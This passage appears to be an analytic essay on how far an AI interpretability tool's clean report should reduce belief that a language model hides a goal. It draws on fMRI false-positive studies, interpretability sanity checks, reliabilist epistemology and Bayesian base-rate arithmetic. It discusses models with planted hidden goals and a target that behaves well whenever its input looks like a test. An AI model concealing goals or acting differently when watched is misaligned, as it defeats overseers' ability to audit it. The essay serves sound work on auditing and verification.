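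In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. When they analysed the scans, an 81-cubic-millimetre cluster of voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller region in its spine seemed to respond to the photographs.

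The scanner had recorded random noise, and the software had run many tests on it. Bennett and colleagues counted a voxel as active if noise alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in a thousand. A typical scan contains about 130,000 voxels, so around 130 would pass that test even if nothing was happening. When the team applied either of two standard corrections for the number of tests, no active voxels remained in the salmon. Every major software package offered such corrections, but 67 of the 260 relevant studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not used one.

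An AI interpreter that checks a model for many possible goals runs the same risk. Suppose it checks for 200 goals, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each. If the checks are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm on about 87% of models that have none of those goals. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but make real goals easier to miss, so a report that found no goals would be weaker evidence that the model had none.

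The reviewer's 10% false-alarm rate already allows for this if the interpreter checked for as many goals in its tests as on the target. If it checked for fewer goals on the target, it had fewer chances to find one, and its clean report is weaker evidence than the test record suggests.

### Scans of people doing nothing

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested whether the standard corrections work. They took scans of 499 healthy people who had rested in a scanner with no task, made up a timetable of tasks, and used the three most common software packages to search for brain activity that followed it. In other analyses, they drew two random groups from these people and searched for differences between them. Anything the software found was a false positive. With their settings, 5% of analyses should have contained one, and they ran 3 million analyses to find the actual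 rate.

Tests of single voxels kept false positives within the 5% limit. But most researchers used a more sensitive method that looks for clusters of neighbouring voxels. With one common setting, this method produced false positives in 50% or more of analyses (Nichols, *Errata for Cluster failure*, NISOx blog, 2016). Reimers, in *Are FMRI Data Analysis Methods Reliable?* (2016), quotes the *Cluster failure* paper's worst case as "up to 70%".

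The cluster method first marks every voxel above a fairly low threshold, then tests whether any group of neighbouring marked voxels is larger than noise would produce. This test depends on how similar the noise is in voxels a given distance apart. The software modelled that similarity as falling with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it falls more slowly, so noise forms large clusters more often than the model predicted. A stricter first threshold greatly reduced the false-positive rate, although the rate usually stayed above 5%.

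Some researchers instead used a rule of thumb, accepting any cluster above about 80 cubic millimetres if its voxels passed the one-in-a-thousand test. The salmon's cluster would have met this rule. In an earlier version of the work, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) found that the rule gave at least one false cluster in 50–90% of analyses with nearly all the software they tried.

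The 2016 paper overstated its consequences. It originally said that its results questioned the validity of "some 40,000 fMRI studies". *Correction for Eklund et al., Cluster failure* (2016) changed this to "a number of" studies and referred to weakly significant results. Nichols, who regretted the 40,000 figure, estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the worst setting and another 13,000 had not corrected for multiple comparisons. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) later put the number that used the worst setting at about 2,500 out of 23,000. Even those papers are not necessarily wrong, because a strong effect would survive a better analysis.

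Critics also questioned the control. Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that the cluster method fails only with a low first threshold, and that this was well known. Others doubted that the invented timetables were realistic. Eklund and colleagues tried new ones, including some that differed at random from person to person, and still found false positives.

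They did find a problem in the scans from one site, Oulu in Finland. Nothing was supposed to happen in these scans, but signals near a large vein at the top of the head often happened to match the invented tasks, so even a method with few assumptions about noise gave too many false positives. The rate fell to 5% only after they trained a program to remove those signals.

### Clean models that have had the same training

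Resting scans made a good control because they had everything a real study would have except the task. The clean models in an interpreter's test record should likewise resemble the planted-goal models in everything except the goal. If the developers used clean models that had no extra training, the interpreter may have learned to detect the extra training rather than the goal.

They can check this with sham training, much as some surgical trials include a sham operation. They would train copies of the same model for just as long and by the same method, but on harmless material. Suppose the interpreter flags 80% of the models with planted goals, 10% of the untouched models and 70% of the sham-trained ones. Most of its apparent success would then come from detecting the extra training rather than the planted goal. If it flags only 10% of the sham-trained models, it is responding to something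 more specific than the extra training. The reviewer should find out whether her 10% came from untouched or sham-trained models.

She should also distinguish a measured error rate from a nominal one. The 5% in the fMRI software was nominal, since it depended on assumptions about noise that turned out to be false. An interpreter's output may likewise include a figure of 95% confidence that the target has no hidden goal. The interpreter generates that figure itself, and only tests on models whose goals are already known can show how often such outputs are wrong.

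### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

Researchers have run similar controls on methods for interpreting AI models. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones. Some popular methods for highlighting the parts of a picture that mattered to the classifier still produced much the same highlights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for language models. They studied sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break a model's activations down into components, with only a few active at a time. There can be tens of thousands of components, so researchers have a language model read passages in which a component was active and write a description, such as "words about contracts". To score the description, a language model uses it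 to judge which marked words really activated the component.

Heap and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with random weights. In the larger models, the trained and random versions received similar scores. Scores fell almost to chance only in another control, where the team replaced the numbers representing each word with new random ones every time the word appeared.

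In a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about contracts, a component may still respond to the word "contract" because the same word produces related activations each time it appears. Describing the component as responding to that word would be correct. A high score for this description is therefore evidence that it fits the component, but not that training produced the component, because the score would have been high without training.

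A different measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each component's activity was spread across different words. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers dealt with more abstract ideas. In the random models, most components kept responding to only one or a few words.

The paper was earlier titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites it under that title. The new title is more cautious and attributes the problem to the scores rather than the autoencoders. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that autoencoders may still find real features in trained models. They tested one family of models, and in the smallest, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. In 2023, Trenton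 Bricken and colleagues also found that the scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

When an interpreter reports that a target model favours one supplier, the equivalent control is to run the interpreter on a copy of the model with random weights. If it reports the same preference in the copy, the original report is no evidence about the target. This test is lenient because a random model produces gibberish that an interpreter could easily recognise. A stricter test would use a copy saved before the stage of training suspected of creating the preference.

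Neither copy would be much use for checking a report of "no hidden goal". That report would be correct for a random model, so an interpreter that gave it for every model would pass. A control has to be a case where the claim is false, so checking this report requires a model that does have a hidden goal.

### Whose knowledge is in the report

An AI interpreter is itself a language model, trained on a great deal of text about the world, including text about AI. It could therefore produce a plausible report without using anything inside the target.

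In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in two methods that have one language model describe another's activations. LIT trains the describing model to do this, while Patchscopes can use a model as it is. They call information privileged if someone can get it by examining the internal states of the model being described but not by prompting that model.

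Li and colleagues began with questions that earlier researchers had used to show that the methods work. The target might process a text about the United States, and the describing model would then have to name the country's currency from the resulting activations. With Meta's Llama in both roles, LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly on average and Patchscopes 38%. Li and colleagues then gave the same model only the text and the question, with no activations, and it also scored 64%. With Ministral, a model from another company, the scores were 68% without activations, 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. Success on these questions was therefore no evidence that either method had revealed anything beyond the text.

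A better test needs facts that only the target has learned. Li and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of fictional people, with invented countries, foods and games, and confirmed that it had learned them. Neither method recovered any of these facts from the target's activations. In another version, they used real countries and foods but shuffled them among the characters. The describing model's answers then matched what a character's name would suggest more often than what the target had learned.

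They also reversed the arrangement, so that the describing model had learned about the invented people and the target had not. An accurate reader of the target's activations should therefore have had nothing to report. Patchscopes was still right 37% of the time and LIT 27%, averaged over six kinds of fact. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky, since each question had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes had many attempts at each. But the averages were 35% and 24% when the target had learned the facts too, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference.

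These experiments used fairly small models and mostly factual questions, and Li and colleagues still consider the approach promising. AuditBench provides some counterevidence. On one of its models, the agent did far better with an activation oracle than with chat alone, which is hard to explain if the oracle drew nothing from the target model.

The danger is greater for goals than for currencies, because people have written so much about what AI systems might want. An interpreter trained on that writing could report that a model seeks power or flatters its users because these are familiar stories. To test for this, the developers could give the interpreter the same text with activations from another model that has an unusual planted goal. If the report doesn't change, it came from the text or the interpreter's training. Li and colleagues suggest a similar test, using questions that the two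 models would answer differently.

The interpreter may also report that nothing is wrong with the target because its instructions mention that a respected company built the model. The developers could repeat the audit with the company's name removed, or attach the name to a model with a planted goal, and see whether the verdict changes.

### An all-clear without an examination

The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who fishes with a net whose holes are two inches wide and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. An interpreter that can't detect a certain kind of goal would make the same mistake by reporting that a model has no such goal. But the same report may also come from an interpreter that never examined the model at all.

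This could easily happen if, for example, a software fault delivered an empty file of activations, or the target failed to answer the interpreter's questions before a deadline. An older kind of program would probably stop with an error message, but a language model can always write a fluent paragraph, and it may write that it found no hidden goal. The 80% detection rate doesn't apply to these cases, because it comes from runs in which the interpreter did examine its targets.

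Home tests for infections deal with this by including a control line, which appears when the sample has travelled along the strip, whether or not the person is infected. If the line is missing, the user discards the test instead of treating it as negative. Developers could build a similar check for an interpreter by training a harmless invented fact, such as the favourite food of a person who doesn't exist, into a copy of the target and leaving that fact out of every prompt. The interpreter would then examine the copy and the target in a random order, without labels showing which was which. If it reported the fact for the copy and not for the target, it would have obtained information from inside the copy.

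Finding an invented food shows only that the interpreter was connected. It does not prove that the interpreter would find a goal, just as a control line does not prove that a test strip would detect a faint infection. The developers should also feed the interpreter random numbers in place of activations, and it should respond "cannot tell". If it reports "no hidden goal" instead, the reviewer needs a record showing that the target's real activations reached the interpreter during her audit.

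### The driver and her fuel gauge

All these controls take work, and it would be easier to let an instrument vouch for itself. In *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), the philosopher Jonathan Vogel used a story about a driver named Roxanne to explain what is wrong with this. Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. The gauge is in fact reliable, but she has never checked it and has no evidence that it is. Her reasoning goes like this:

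1. She looks at the gauge and sees that it reads "full".
2. Because it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full.
3. She puts these beliefs together and concludes that the gauge is right on this occasion.
4. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, because she would have counted just as many successes if the needle had been stuck. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping, after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

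Simple reliabilism nevertheless seems to permit every step. Her eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". The gauge is reliable too, so she is justified in believing that the tank is full, even though she can't show that the gauge works. The third step is a valid deduction, and the last is an ordinary generalisation from many cases. Vogel was arguing against reliabilism about knowledge, but the steps are the same for justified belief. If reliabilism permits these steps, anyone who owns a reliable instrument can establish that it is reliable without testing it.

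Hilary Kornblith replied in 2009 that reliabilists should judge the procedure as a whole. Someone who checks a gauge only against itself will conclude that it is reliable whether or not it is. The procedure is therefore an unreliable way to find out whether a gauge works, so reliabilists should reject it after all.

This reply seems right about Roxanne, but it faces the generality problem. A critic could describe her reasoning as generalising from many true observations, which is usually reliable, so Kornblith has to explain why "checking an instrument against itself" is the relevant type of process. Whichever description is right, the reviewer can reject such a check because a broken instrument would also have passed it. To test her gauge properly, Roxanne could drain the tank, pour in a measured amount of fuel and see where the needle stops.

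### A model that grades its own explanations

A model that grades its own explanations may be doing what Roxanne did when she used a gauge's own readings to check the gauge. Suppose the interpreter reports that a pattern in the target's activations represents a preference for one supplier, and its developers then ask the same interpreter whether this is correct. If it misread the pattern the first time, it will probably misread it again and give the explanation a high grade. Even an average grade of nine out of ten across a thousand explanations would therefore be little evidence that they are correct.

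The grader may also be biased. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models gave their own summaries higher marks than summaries by others, even when people judged the two equally good.

Using the same model to write descriptions and to grade them is not always circular. In the experiments of Heap and colleagues, a single Llama model wrote descriptions of components and then used them to judge which words had activated each one. The score came from comparing those judgements with recorded activations, which the Llama model could not change. A bad description could therefore receive a low score, as happened in the control that used random numbers in place of words. Some circularity may remain, because the same model is likely to read a vague phrase the same way both times. Using a different model as the grader would help with that.

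The reviewer should ask what could have lowered the grade. A description of a component can get a lower grade if it doesn't match the record of the component's activity. The grader may have no comparable record for a report of "no hidden goal".

### Hacking's two microscopes

Controls can rule out a particular kind of artefact, but they leave other kinds open. Agreement between very different instruments can provide more positive evidence. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued this in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), using an example from cell biology.

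Under an electron microscope, small dark dots called dense bodies are visible in blood platelets. To find out whether the dots were real parts of the platelets or artefacts of the microscope, biologists placed platelets on a metal grid with labelled squares, so that they could find the same cell again under a fluorescence microscope. The fluorescence microscope showed the same arrangement of dots in the same squares.

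The electron microscope forms an image from electrons that pass through the specimen, while the fluorescence microscope collects light that the specimen gives off after absorbing light of another colour. These processes have almost no physics in common. Hacking thought it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if they repeatedly produced the same pattern and the pattern was an artefact in both. He concluded only that the biologists could be confident the dots were real, without knowing what they were or what they did.

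This is stronger than the agreement between simulations in robustness analysis, because both microscopes examined the actual cells.

For a goal claim, the two instruments could be an interpreter that reads activations and a team of people who study the target's behaviour without seeing the activations or the interpreter's report. Suppose the target could favour any of fifty suppliers, and the interpreter and the team both name the same one. Two random guesses would match only one time in fifty, so the agreement needs an explanation, and a real preference is a good one. As with the dense bodies, the agreement would show that something was there, but not yet that it should be called a goal.

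Agreement between two interpreters is much weaker evidence when both report no hidden goal. The microscopes were convincing because both showed the same arrangement of dots on a grid, out of countless possible arrangements. Two broken microscopes would also agree every time if they produced only blank photographs. Likewise, two reports of no hidden goal count for something only if each interpreter would probably have issued a warning had there been a goal.

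### When errors are not independent

Hacking's argument also requires that the instruments do not tend to make the same errors. Biologists used to see folded structures called mesosomes in electron micrographs of bacteria, and some proposed functions for them. By the 1980s most had concluded that mesosomes were damage from the chemicals used to prepare the cells. A second microscope of a different design would have shown them too if its users had prepared their bacteria the same way.

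The effect on a clean report can be large. Suppose two interpreters each miss 20% of planted-goal models. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same model in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of cases. Now suppose that one planted goal in ten is of a kind that neither can detect. To reach 20% overall, each must also miss one in nine of the remaining models. The share that both miss is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11

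or about 11%, nearly three times as high. If they always miss the same models, it is 20% and the second interpreter adds nothing.

Language models seem to make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Two interpreters from different companies may still have learned from much of the same text, and their developers may have trained both on the same planted goals.

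The shared cause may even lie in the target model. If the target behaves well whenever its input looks like a test, an interpreter that questions it and a team that studies its behaviour could both conclude that it has no hidden goal, however different their methods are. The reviewer would do better to pair one of them with an interpreter that reads the target's activations during ordinary work.

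Developers can measure part of the problem by running both interpreters on the same 100 planted-goal models and counting the models that both miss. If each interpreter misses 20% of them and the errors are independent, both should miss about four. Eleven or more would suggest a shared blind spot, and developers might learn what it is by examining those models.

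## Working out how far a report should change one's belief

Controls can show that the interpreter's report depends on what is inside the target model, but the reviewer still has to decide how far the report should change her mind. She wants the probability that the model has a hidden goal, given the report she has received. She can't read this directly from her test record, because the 80% there is the probability of a flag if a model has a hidden goal.

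The two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates the difference with deaths in the United States in 2000. About 57% of the people who died that year were 75 or older, but only about 8% of people in that age group died. To get from one figure to the other, we need to know how many people died and how many were 75 or older. The reviewer likewise needs the base rate, which is how common hidden goals are among models like the target.

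### Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule combines the base rate with the error rates. Let H be the claim that the target has a hidden goal, and E the report the interpreter gives. Then

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

Here P(H) is the base rate, and P(E | H) is the probability of this report if the model has a hidden goal. The formula divides the share of all models that have a hidden goal and receive this report by the share of all models that receive this report.

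Nobody knows the base rate, so we assume for now that it is 2%. The table shows the interpreter's expected results for 1,000 models like the target, given that base rate, a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No hidden goal | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 flagged models, 16 have a hidden goal, so a flag would raise the probability of a hidden goal from 2% to about 14%. Of the 886 cleared models, 4 have one, so the clean report the reviewer received lowers the probability to about 0.45%. But if the right sensitivity is the 30% measured on reward-trained models, the interpreter would clear 14 of the 20 models with hidden goals, and the probability after a clean report would be 14 in 896, or about 1.6%, only slightly below the original 2%.

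The rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 2% is odds of 1 to 49. The rule becomes

odds after the report = odds before it × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, the number by which the interpreter's report multiplies the odds. A ratio of 1 would leave them unchanged. For a flag, the ratio is 0.8/0.1, or 8. For a clean report, it is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, but at 30% sensitivity it would be 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

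The ratio also shows which error rate matters most. If the false-alarm rate doubled to 20%, the probability after a clean report would rise only from 0.45% to about 0.5%, but the probability after a flag would fall from 14% to about 7.5%. A reviewer with a clean report should therefore spend most of her effort examining the miss rate.

A flag would be strong evidence even though the model would probably still be clean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives the example of Joe, a random member of a population in which 3% use heroin. He tests positive on a test with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which raises the probability that he uses heroin from 3% to 22.7%. The result is strong incremental evidence because it raises the probability a great deal, but the total evidence that he uses heroin remains weak. A reviewer would commit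 the base-rate fallacy if she overlooked this difference and took a flag to mean that a hidden goal was 80% probable.

If a second interpreter also clears the target, she can multiply the two likelihood ratios only if the interpreters' errors are independent. In that case the probability would fall to about 0.1%. If they share a blind spot and 11% of hidden goals get past both of them, as in the earlier example, it would fall only to about 0.28%, even if their false alarms are independent.

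### Changing the base rate

The 2% is invented, and the answers depend heavily on it.

| Base rate | After a flag (sensitivity 80%) | After a clean report (sensitivity 80%) | After a clean report (sensitivity 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| 2% | 14% | 0.45% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% | 8.0% |
| 30% | 77% | 8.7% | 25% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% | 44% |

Someone who starts at 50% should be more worried after a clean report than someone who starts at 2% should be after a flag.

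The reviewer might hope to estimate the base rate by running the interpreter on many models and counting the flags. At a base rate of 2%, it would flag 11.4% of them, and she could work backwards:

base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

This gives a base rate of 2% (0.014/0.7) if the sensitivity is 80%, but the same count gives 7% (0.014/0.2) if the sensitivity is 30%. If the false-alarm rate is really 11.4% instead of 10%, she would see this count even if no model had a hidden goal. So she can't estimate the base rate this way unless she already knows the error rates very precisely.

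The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who disagree about how probable a claim is may still agree on how well it predicts the evidence. They can then trace any remaining dispute to their starting probabilities. A colleague who thinks 10% of such models have hidden goals can apply the same likelihood ratio to the interpreter's evidence as the reviewer does, and read her answer from a different row. But they also have to agree on the sensitivity, which is in dispute here too.

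### Why accuracy is the wrong score

At a base rate of 2%, the interpreter is right about 898 of the 1,000 models (16 with a hidden goal and 882 without), so its accuracy is 89.8%. The program that always prints "no hidden goal" would be right about 98% of them, but the likelihood ratio of its report is 1, so a reviewer who read it should still put the probability of a hidden goal at 2%.

Palermos (2023), in *Dimensional Reliabilism*, argues that epistemologists have treated reliability as one quantity when it is at least four. Requiring mostly true beliefs doesn't specify which true beliefs to compare with which false ones, and statisticians have separate names for the possible comparisons.

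| Measure | What it measures | Interpreter | Program that always prints "no hidden goal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged models that have a hidden goal | 14% | Undefined, as it flags none |
| Negative predictive value | Share of cleared models that have no hidden goal | 99.5% | 98% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of models with a hidden goal that it flags | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity | Share of models without a hidden goal that it clears | 90% | 100% |

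A process can do well on some measures of reliability and badly on others. Palermos imagines a cat detector that examines 11 cats and 1,090 other animals. It recognises 10 of the cats and correctly rejects 1,000 of the other animals, so its recall and specificity are both above 90%. But it mistakes the remaining 90 for cats, so only 10 of the 100 animals it labels as cats are cats.

In Palermos's view, the measure that matters depends on what a person wants to know. An art collector considering one painting needs high precision, so that she can believe the verdict that it is a Picasso. If she wants to buy every Picasso, she also needs high recall. Like the collector considering one painting, the reviewer cares about a single case, but her verdict is negative, so the corresponding measure is the negative predictive value.

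That value is 99.5%, but most of it comes from the assumption that hidden goals are rare, since the useless program scores 98% without examining anything. If the reviewer told others that 99.5% of cleared models are safe, she would mainly be repeating an invented base rate. She therefore also needs the recall, even though she is judging only one model.

### Adler's widget inspector

Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, uses a similar example against reliabilism. A factory makes widgets, and exactly one in every thousand is defective. The managers give two inspectors, Smith and Jones, a device for detecting the defect. Smith ignores it, plays a video game and stamps every widget "OK". He is right 999 times in 1,000. Jones tests each widget carefully, but people using the device make about three mistakes per 1,000 widgets, so she is right only about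 997 times.

When his manager complains, Smith offers to bet on any widget he and Jones disagree about. They disagree only when Jones calls a widget defective. Out of a million widgets, she would correctly reject 997 of the 1,000 defective ones and wrongly reject 2,997 of the 999,000 good ones, so Smith would win about three quarters of the bets.

Adler disagrees with the simple reliabilist view that Smith's beliefs are at least as well justified as Jones's. Jones can know that a widget she has tested is OK, but Smith can't, just as the holder of one ticket in a large, fair lottery can't know in advance that it will lose. Smith is entitled to believe that a widget is 99.9% likely to be OK, but not simply that it is OK, because he would have stamped it even if it had been defective.

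A third inspector, Brown, tests widgets as Jones does and then applies Bayes's rule. When the device reads "OK", he can be 99.9997% sure that the widget is fine, so he does better than either colleague. Adler doesn't think this saves reliabilism, because when the device reads "defect", Brown must either accept the result outright, as Jones does, or treat it as only a probability, as Smith does.

Brown's choice is even stranger because a widget that the device flags as defective has only a 25% chance of being defective. If Brown always stamped the more probable verdict, he would stamp every widget "OK", as Smith does. But he would know which widgets, about four in every thousand, to send for the factory's slow, almost infallible check, and that check would catch 99.7% of the defects. Engineers could use a flag from the interpreter in the same way. At a base rate of 2%, a flagged model is probably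 clean, but the 114 flagged models include 16 of the 20 with hidden goals.

A reliabilist could reply that Smith understands widgets less well than Jones and will therefore form more false beliefs in the long run. Adler answers that this depends on circumstances, such as what else Smith has to judge, and that poor understanding is bad in itself. He thinks that when philosophers moved from causal theories of knowledge to reliability theories, they lost the requirement of an appropriate connection between how a belief arises and what makes it true.

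The simplest repair is to require that a process that justifies a belief have a high success rate and also tend to give a different verdict when the truth is different. The likelihood ratio measures this tendency. Smith's stamp has a ratio of 1, so it gives his manager no information about a particular widget. An "OK" from Jones has a ratio of 0.003/0.997, which lowers the probability of a defect from one in a thousand to about three in a million. Palermos's four measures provide this repair only if we look at more than one of them, because Smith's uninformative stamp still has a negative predictive value of 99.9%.

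This repair makes the connection a matter of degree. At 30% sensitivity, the interpreter's clean report has a ratio of 0.78, which is uncomfortably close to Smith's. An average can also hide a complete lack of connection for one kind of goal. If the interpreter can't detect that kind at all, it treats every model with that goal as Smith treats widgets, even if its overall record looks more like Jones's.

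### A perfect score on a small test

The calculations so far treat the error rates as exact, but developers estimate them from a limited number of test models. If a better interpreter flagged all 56 planted-goal models in a test, its measured miss rate would be zero, but its true miss rate could still be well above zero. If its true miss rate were m and the tests were independent, it would flag all 56 with probability (1 − m)⁵⁶. This probability falls to 5% when m is about 5.2%, which is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. A higher miss rate would have produced at least one miss more than 95% of the time.

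Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend dividing 3 by the number of patients as an approximation when there are more than 30. For 56 patients, this gives 5.4%.

The calculation assumes that the 56 results are independent, but in a collection like AuditBench each behaviour appears in four models, and some behaviours are much easier to find than others. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their agent, using chat alone, identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. An interpreter that finds a behaviour in one model is therefore more likely to find it in the other three.

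If only the 14 behaviours count as independent tests, the upper bound rises to about 19%. The right bound probably lies between the two figures, because the four models with a given behaviour had different training. Running the interpreter 16 times on each model would give 896 results, and treating these as independent would give a bound of about 0.3%. The extra runs would show how consistent the interpreter was but would not add any new kinds of goal.

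Many tests of new auditing methods are smaller still. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a small part of a model's weights on blatant examples of an unwanted behaviour. They expect a model that already has a hidden form of the behaviour to learn it more readily. The method distinguished all seven AuditBench models they tried from the ordinary model those were built on. Even a perfect score on seven independent tests gives a 95% upper bound of about 35% on the miss rate. Kane and colleagues also chose models that clearly showed their planted behaviour in a prespecified check, so the result is little evidence of how well the method detects fainter behaviours.

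An upper bound on the miss rate is a useful warning, but the reviewer shouldn't use it as the miss rate in Bayes's rule. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) cautions that using 95% bounds to be conservative may backfire in later calculations. For example, an interpreter that missed none of 14 goals has an upper bound of 19%, while one that missed 150 of 1,000 has an upper bound of about 17%. Choosing by the bounds would favour the second interpreter, although the first is probably better.

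Bayes's rule uses the average miss rate, weighted by how plausible each possible rate is. The reviewer can calculate it by adding imaginary earlier results that represent what she believed before the test. If she adds one miss and one success to the 14 successes, the average is 1/16, or about 6%. If she adds half a miss and half a success, it is about 3%. Statisticians have defended both as neutral starting points, yet the first gives nearly twice the miss rate of the second.

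The paper recommends using real background information instead. If the reviewer knows that similar interpreters often miss goals, she might add five imaginary results, two of them misses. The average is then 2/19, or about 11%. Her choice of five is a judgement, but she can explain it and others can change it.

### Errors that hardly change the rate

A miss rate counts every miss equally. Paul Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that this is a serious weakness in reliabilism about algorithms. Durán, replying in the 2025 defence of reliabilism, says Humphreys was concerned with "statistically insignificant but serious errors", meaning badly wrong outputs too rare to affect the success rate. Humphreys held that even one such error can oblige us to stop treating an algorithm as reliable.

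Durán gives the example of a program that identifies suspects from images of their faces. It has an excellent record, but then it names the wrong person. The mistake matters less if investigators also have DNA evidence that can expose it. It is more dangerous when there is no DNA evidence and the program becomes an independent source of knowledge. A clean report about a model's goals is also used as an independent source of knowledge when it ends an investigation.

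Bayes's rule can explain why Humphreys's conclusion is sometimes right, because an error that barely changes an interpreter's accuracy can still be strong evidence of a fault. One more mistake in 1,000 verdicts would lower the accuracy of the reviewer's interpreter only from 89.8% to 89.7%. But suppose the mistake is clearing a model that had stated its hidden goal in plain words. A sound interpreter might do this once in 1,000 such cases, and one with a serious fault might do it half the time. If the reviewer had thought there was a 1% chance of such a fault, she should now think it about 83% likely.

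This explanation doesn't support withdrawing trust after every serious error. A sound interpreter will sometimes miss a well-hidden goal, so such a miss is much weaker evidence of a fault, even if its consequences are terrible. Those consequences matter when deciding what to do with the report, rather than how far to believe it.

### Durán's conditions

Durán accepts that Humphreys has found a real problem, and thinks it affects every theory of how algorithms justify beliefs, not just reliabilism. He traces serious errors to reliability indicators that are inadequate, incorrect or missing, as with the masked faces, the criminal-face network and Kathryn's pets. He then sets out when users may keep, suspend, revise or override their assessment of an algorithm instead of simply abandoning it.

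Users may keep their assessment of an algorithm if its error was bad luck. A student who understands the mathematics may still guess one answer wrongly, and a computer may suffer a fault that never happens again. Durán's test is to rerun the algorithm to see whether the error recurs.

An error may be systematic even if it doesn't recur on a rerun, especially when the algorithm's output is partly random. If an interpreter misses a certain kind of goal in half of its runs, that weakness is systematic, but a single rerun has an even chance of making the miss look like bad luck. Some failures also can't be rerun. Durán acknowledges this about the Ariane 5 rocket and attributes its loss to an incorrect indicator instead.

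An inadequate indicator calls for suspending the assessment until conditions return in which the indicator holds. Durán compares this with seeing a barn on a clear day and in fog. People don't conclude from the fog that their eyesight is bad, and they can rely on it again when the fog lifts. Border officers who stop relying on a face-recognition program because of masks can also resume when the masks come off or when engineers add a method that works on covered faces.

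When an indicator is incorrect, users were relying on the wrong evidence from the start, even though the circumstances haven't changed. They may keep using an indicator only until a better one becomes available that would make them give up their belief in the output, and they must then revise their assessment. In the criminal-face case, the better indicator would draw on theories of crime instead of facial traits. Because the replacement may lead to new serious errors, Durán adds that no further indicator should defeat it.

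When an indicator is missing, Durán relies on the community's power to overrule the other indicators, which he calls an "epistemic precautionary principle". He wants doctors to recheck a program's critical outputs, such as the one from NarxCare that labelled Kathryn a drug misuser, but not every output, since that would defeat the program's purpose. He concedes that this means partly relying on people again.

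These conditions make reliabilism more flexible, and they answer Humphreys well when an error limits where an algorithm works without discrediting it everywhere. For example, Durán still considers BenevolentAI reliable about baricitinib except for patients with weakened immunity. But his conditions require a good deal of judgement. He doesn't specify how similar two runs must be, when one indicator is better than another, or how serious an error has to be. He says in a footnote that he assumes the relevant community can recognise serious errors.

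### When nobody notices the error

That assumption is reasonable for his examples, since a rocket breaks apart and a wrongly accused suspect may have an alibi. But if a report misses one of a model's goals, no complaint may follow, and then the community can't ask whether the error was random or systematic. The community also has no reason to treat this clean report as a critical output that deserves a second look, since it reads like all the others.

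The condition for suspending an assessment is the most helpful here because it doesn't depend on noticing an error. Border officers can see the masks before the program has misidentified anyone. Likewise, the reviewer can learn from training records that the target resembles the reward-trained models, and stop relying on the 80% before anyone finds a missed goal. But she can do this only for differences that somebody has thought to test.

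The duty to revise can also apply before anyone discovers a miss. If someone builds test models with better-hidden goals and the interpreter does badly on them, the reviewer has a better indicator and must use it. Durán doesn't say that anyone has to look for such an indicator. The errors he discusses prompt people to look, but missed goals don't, so his defence also needs the condition that people regularly re-examine outputs that look fine.

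This would require examining many models. At a base rate of 2%, only 4 of the 886 cleared models have a hidden goal. If engineers chose 200 of the 886 at random and examined them with a perfect method, they would have only about a 64% chance of finding even one. No perfect method exists, and a method that shares the interpreter's blind spot would find none of the missed goals that matter most.

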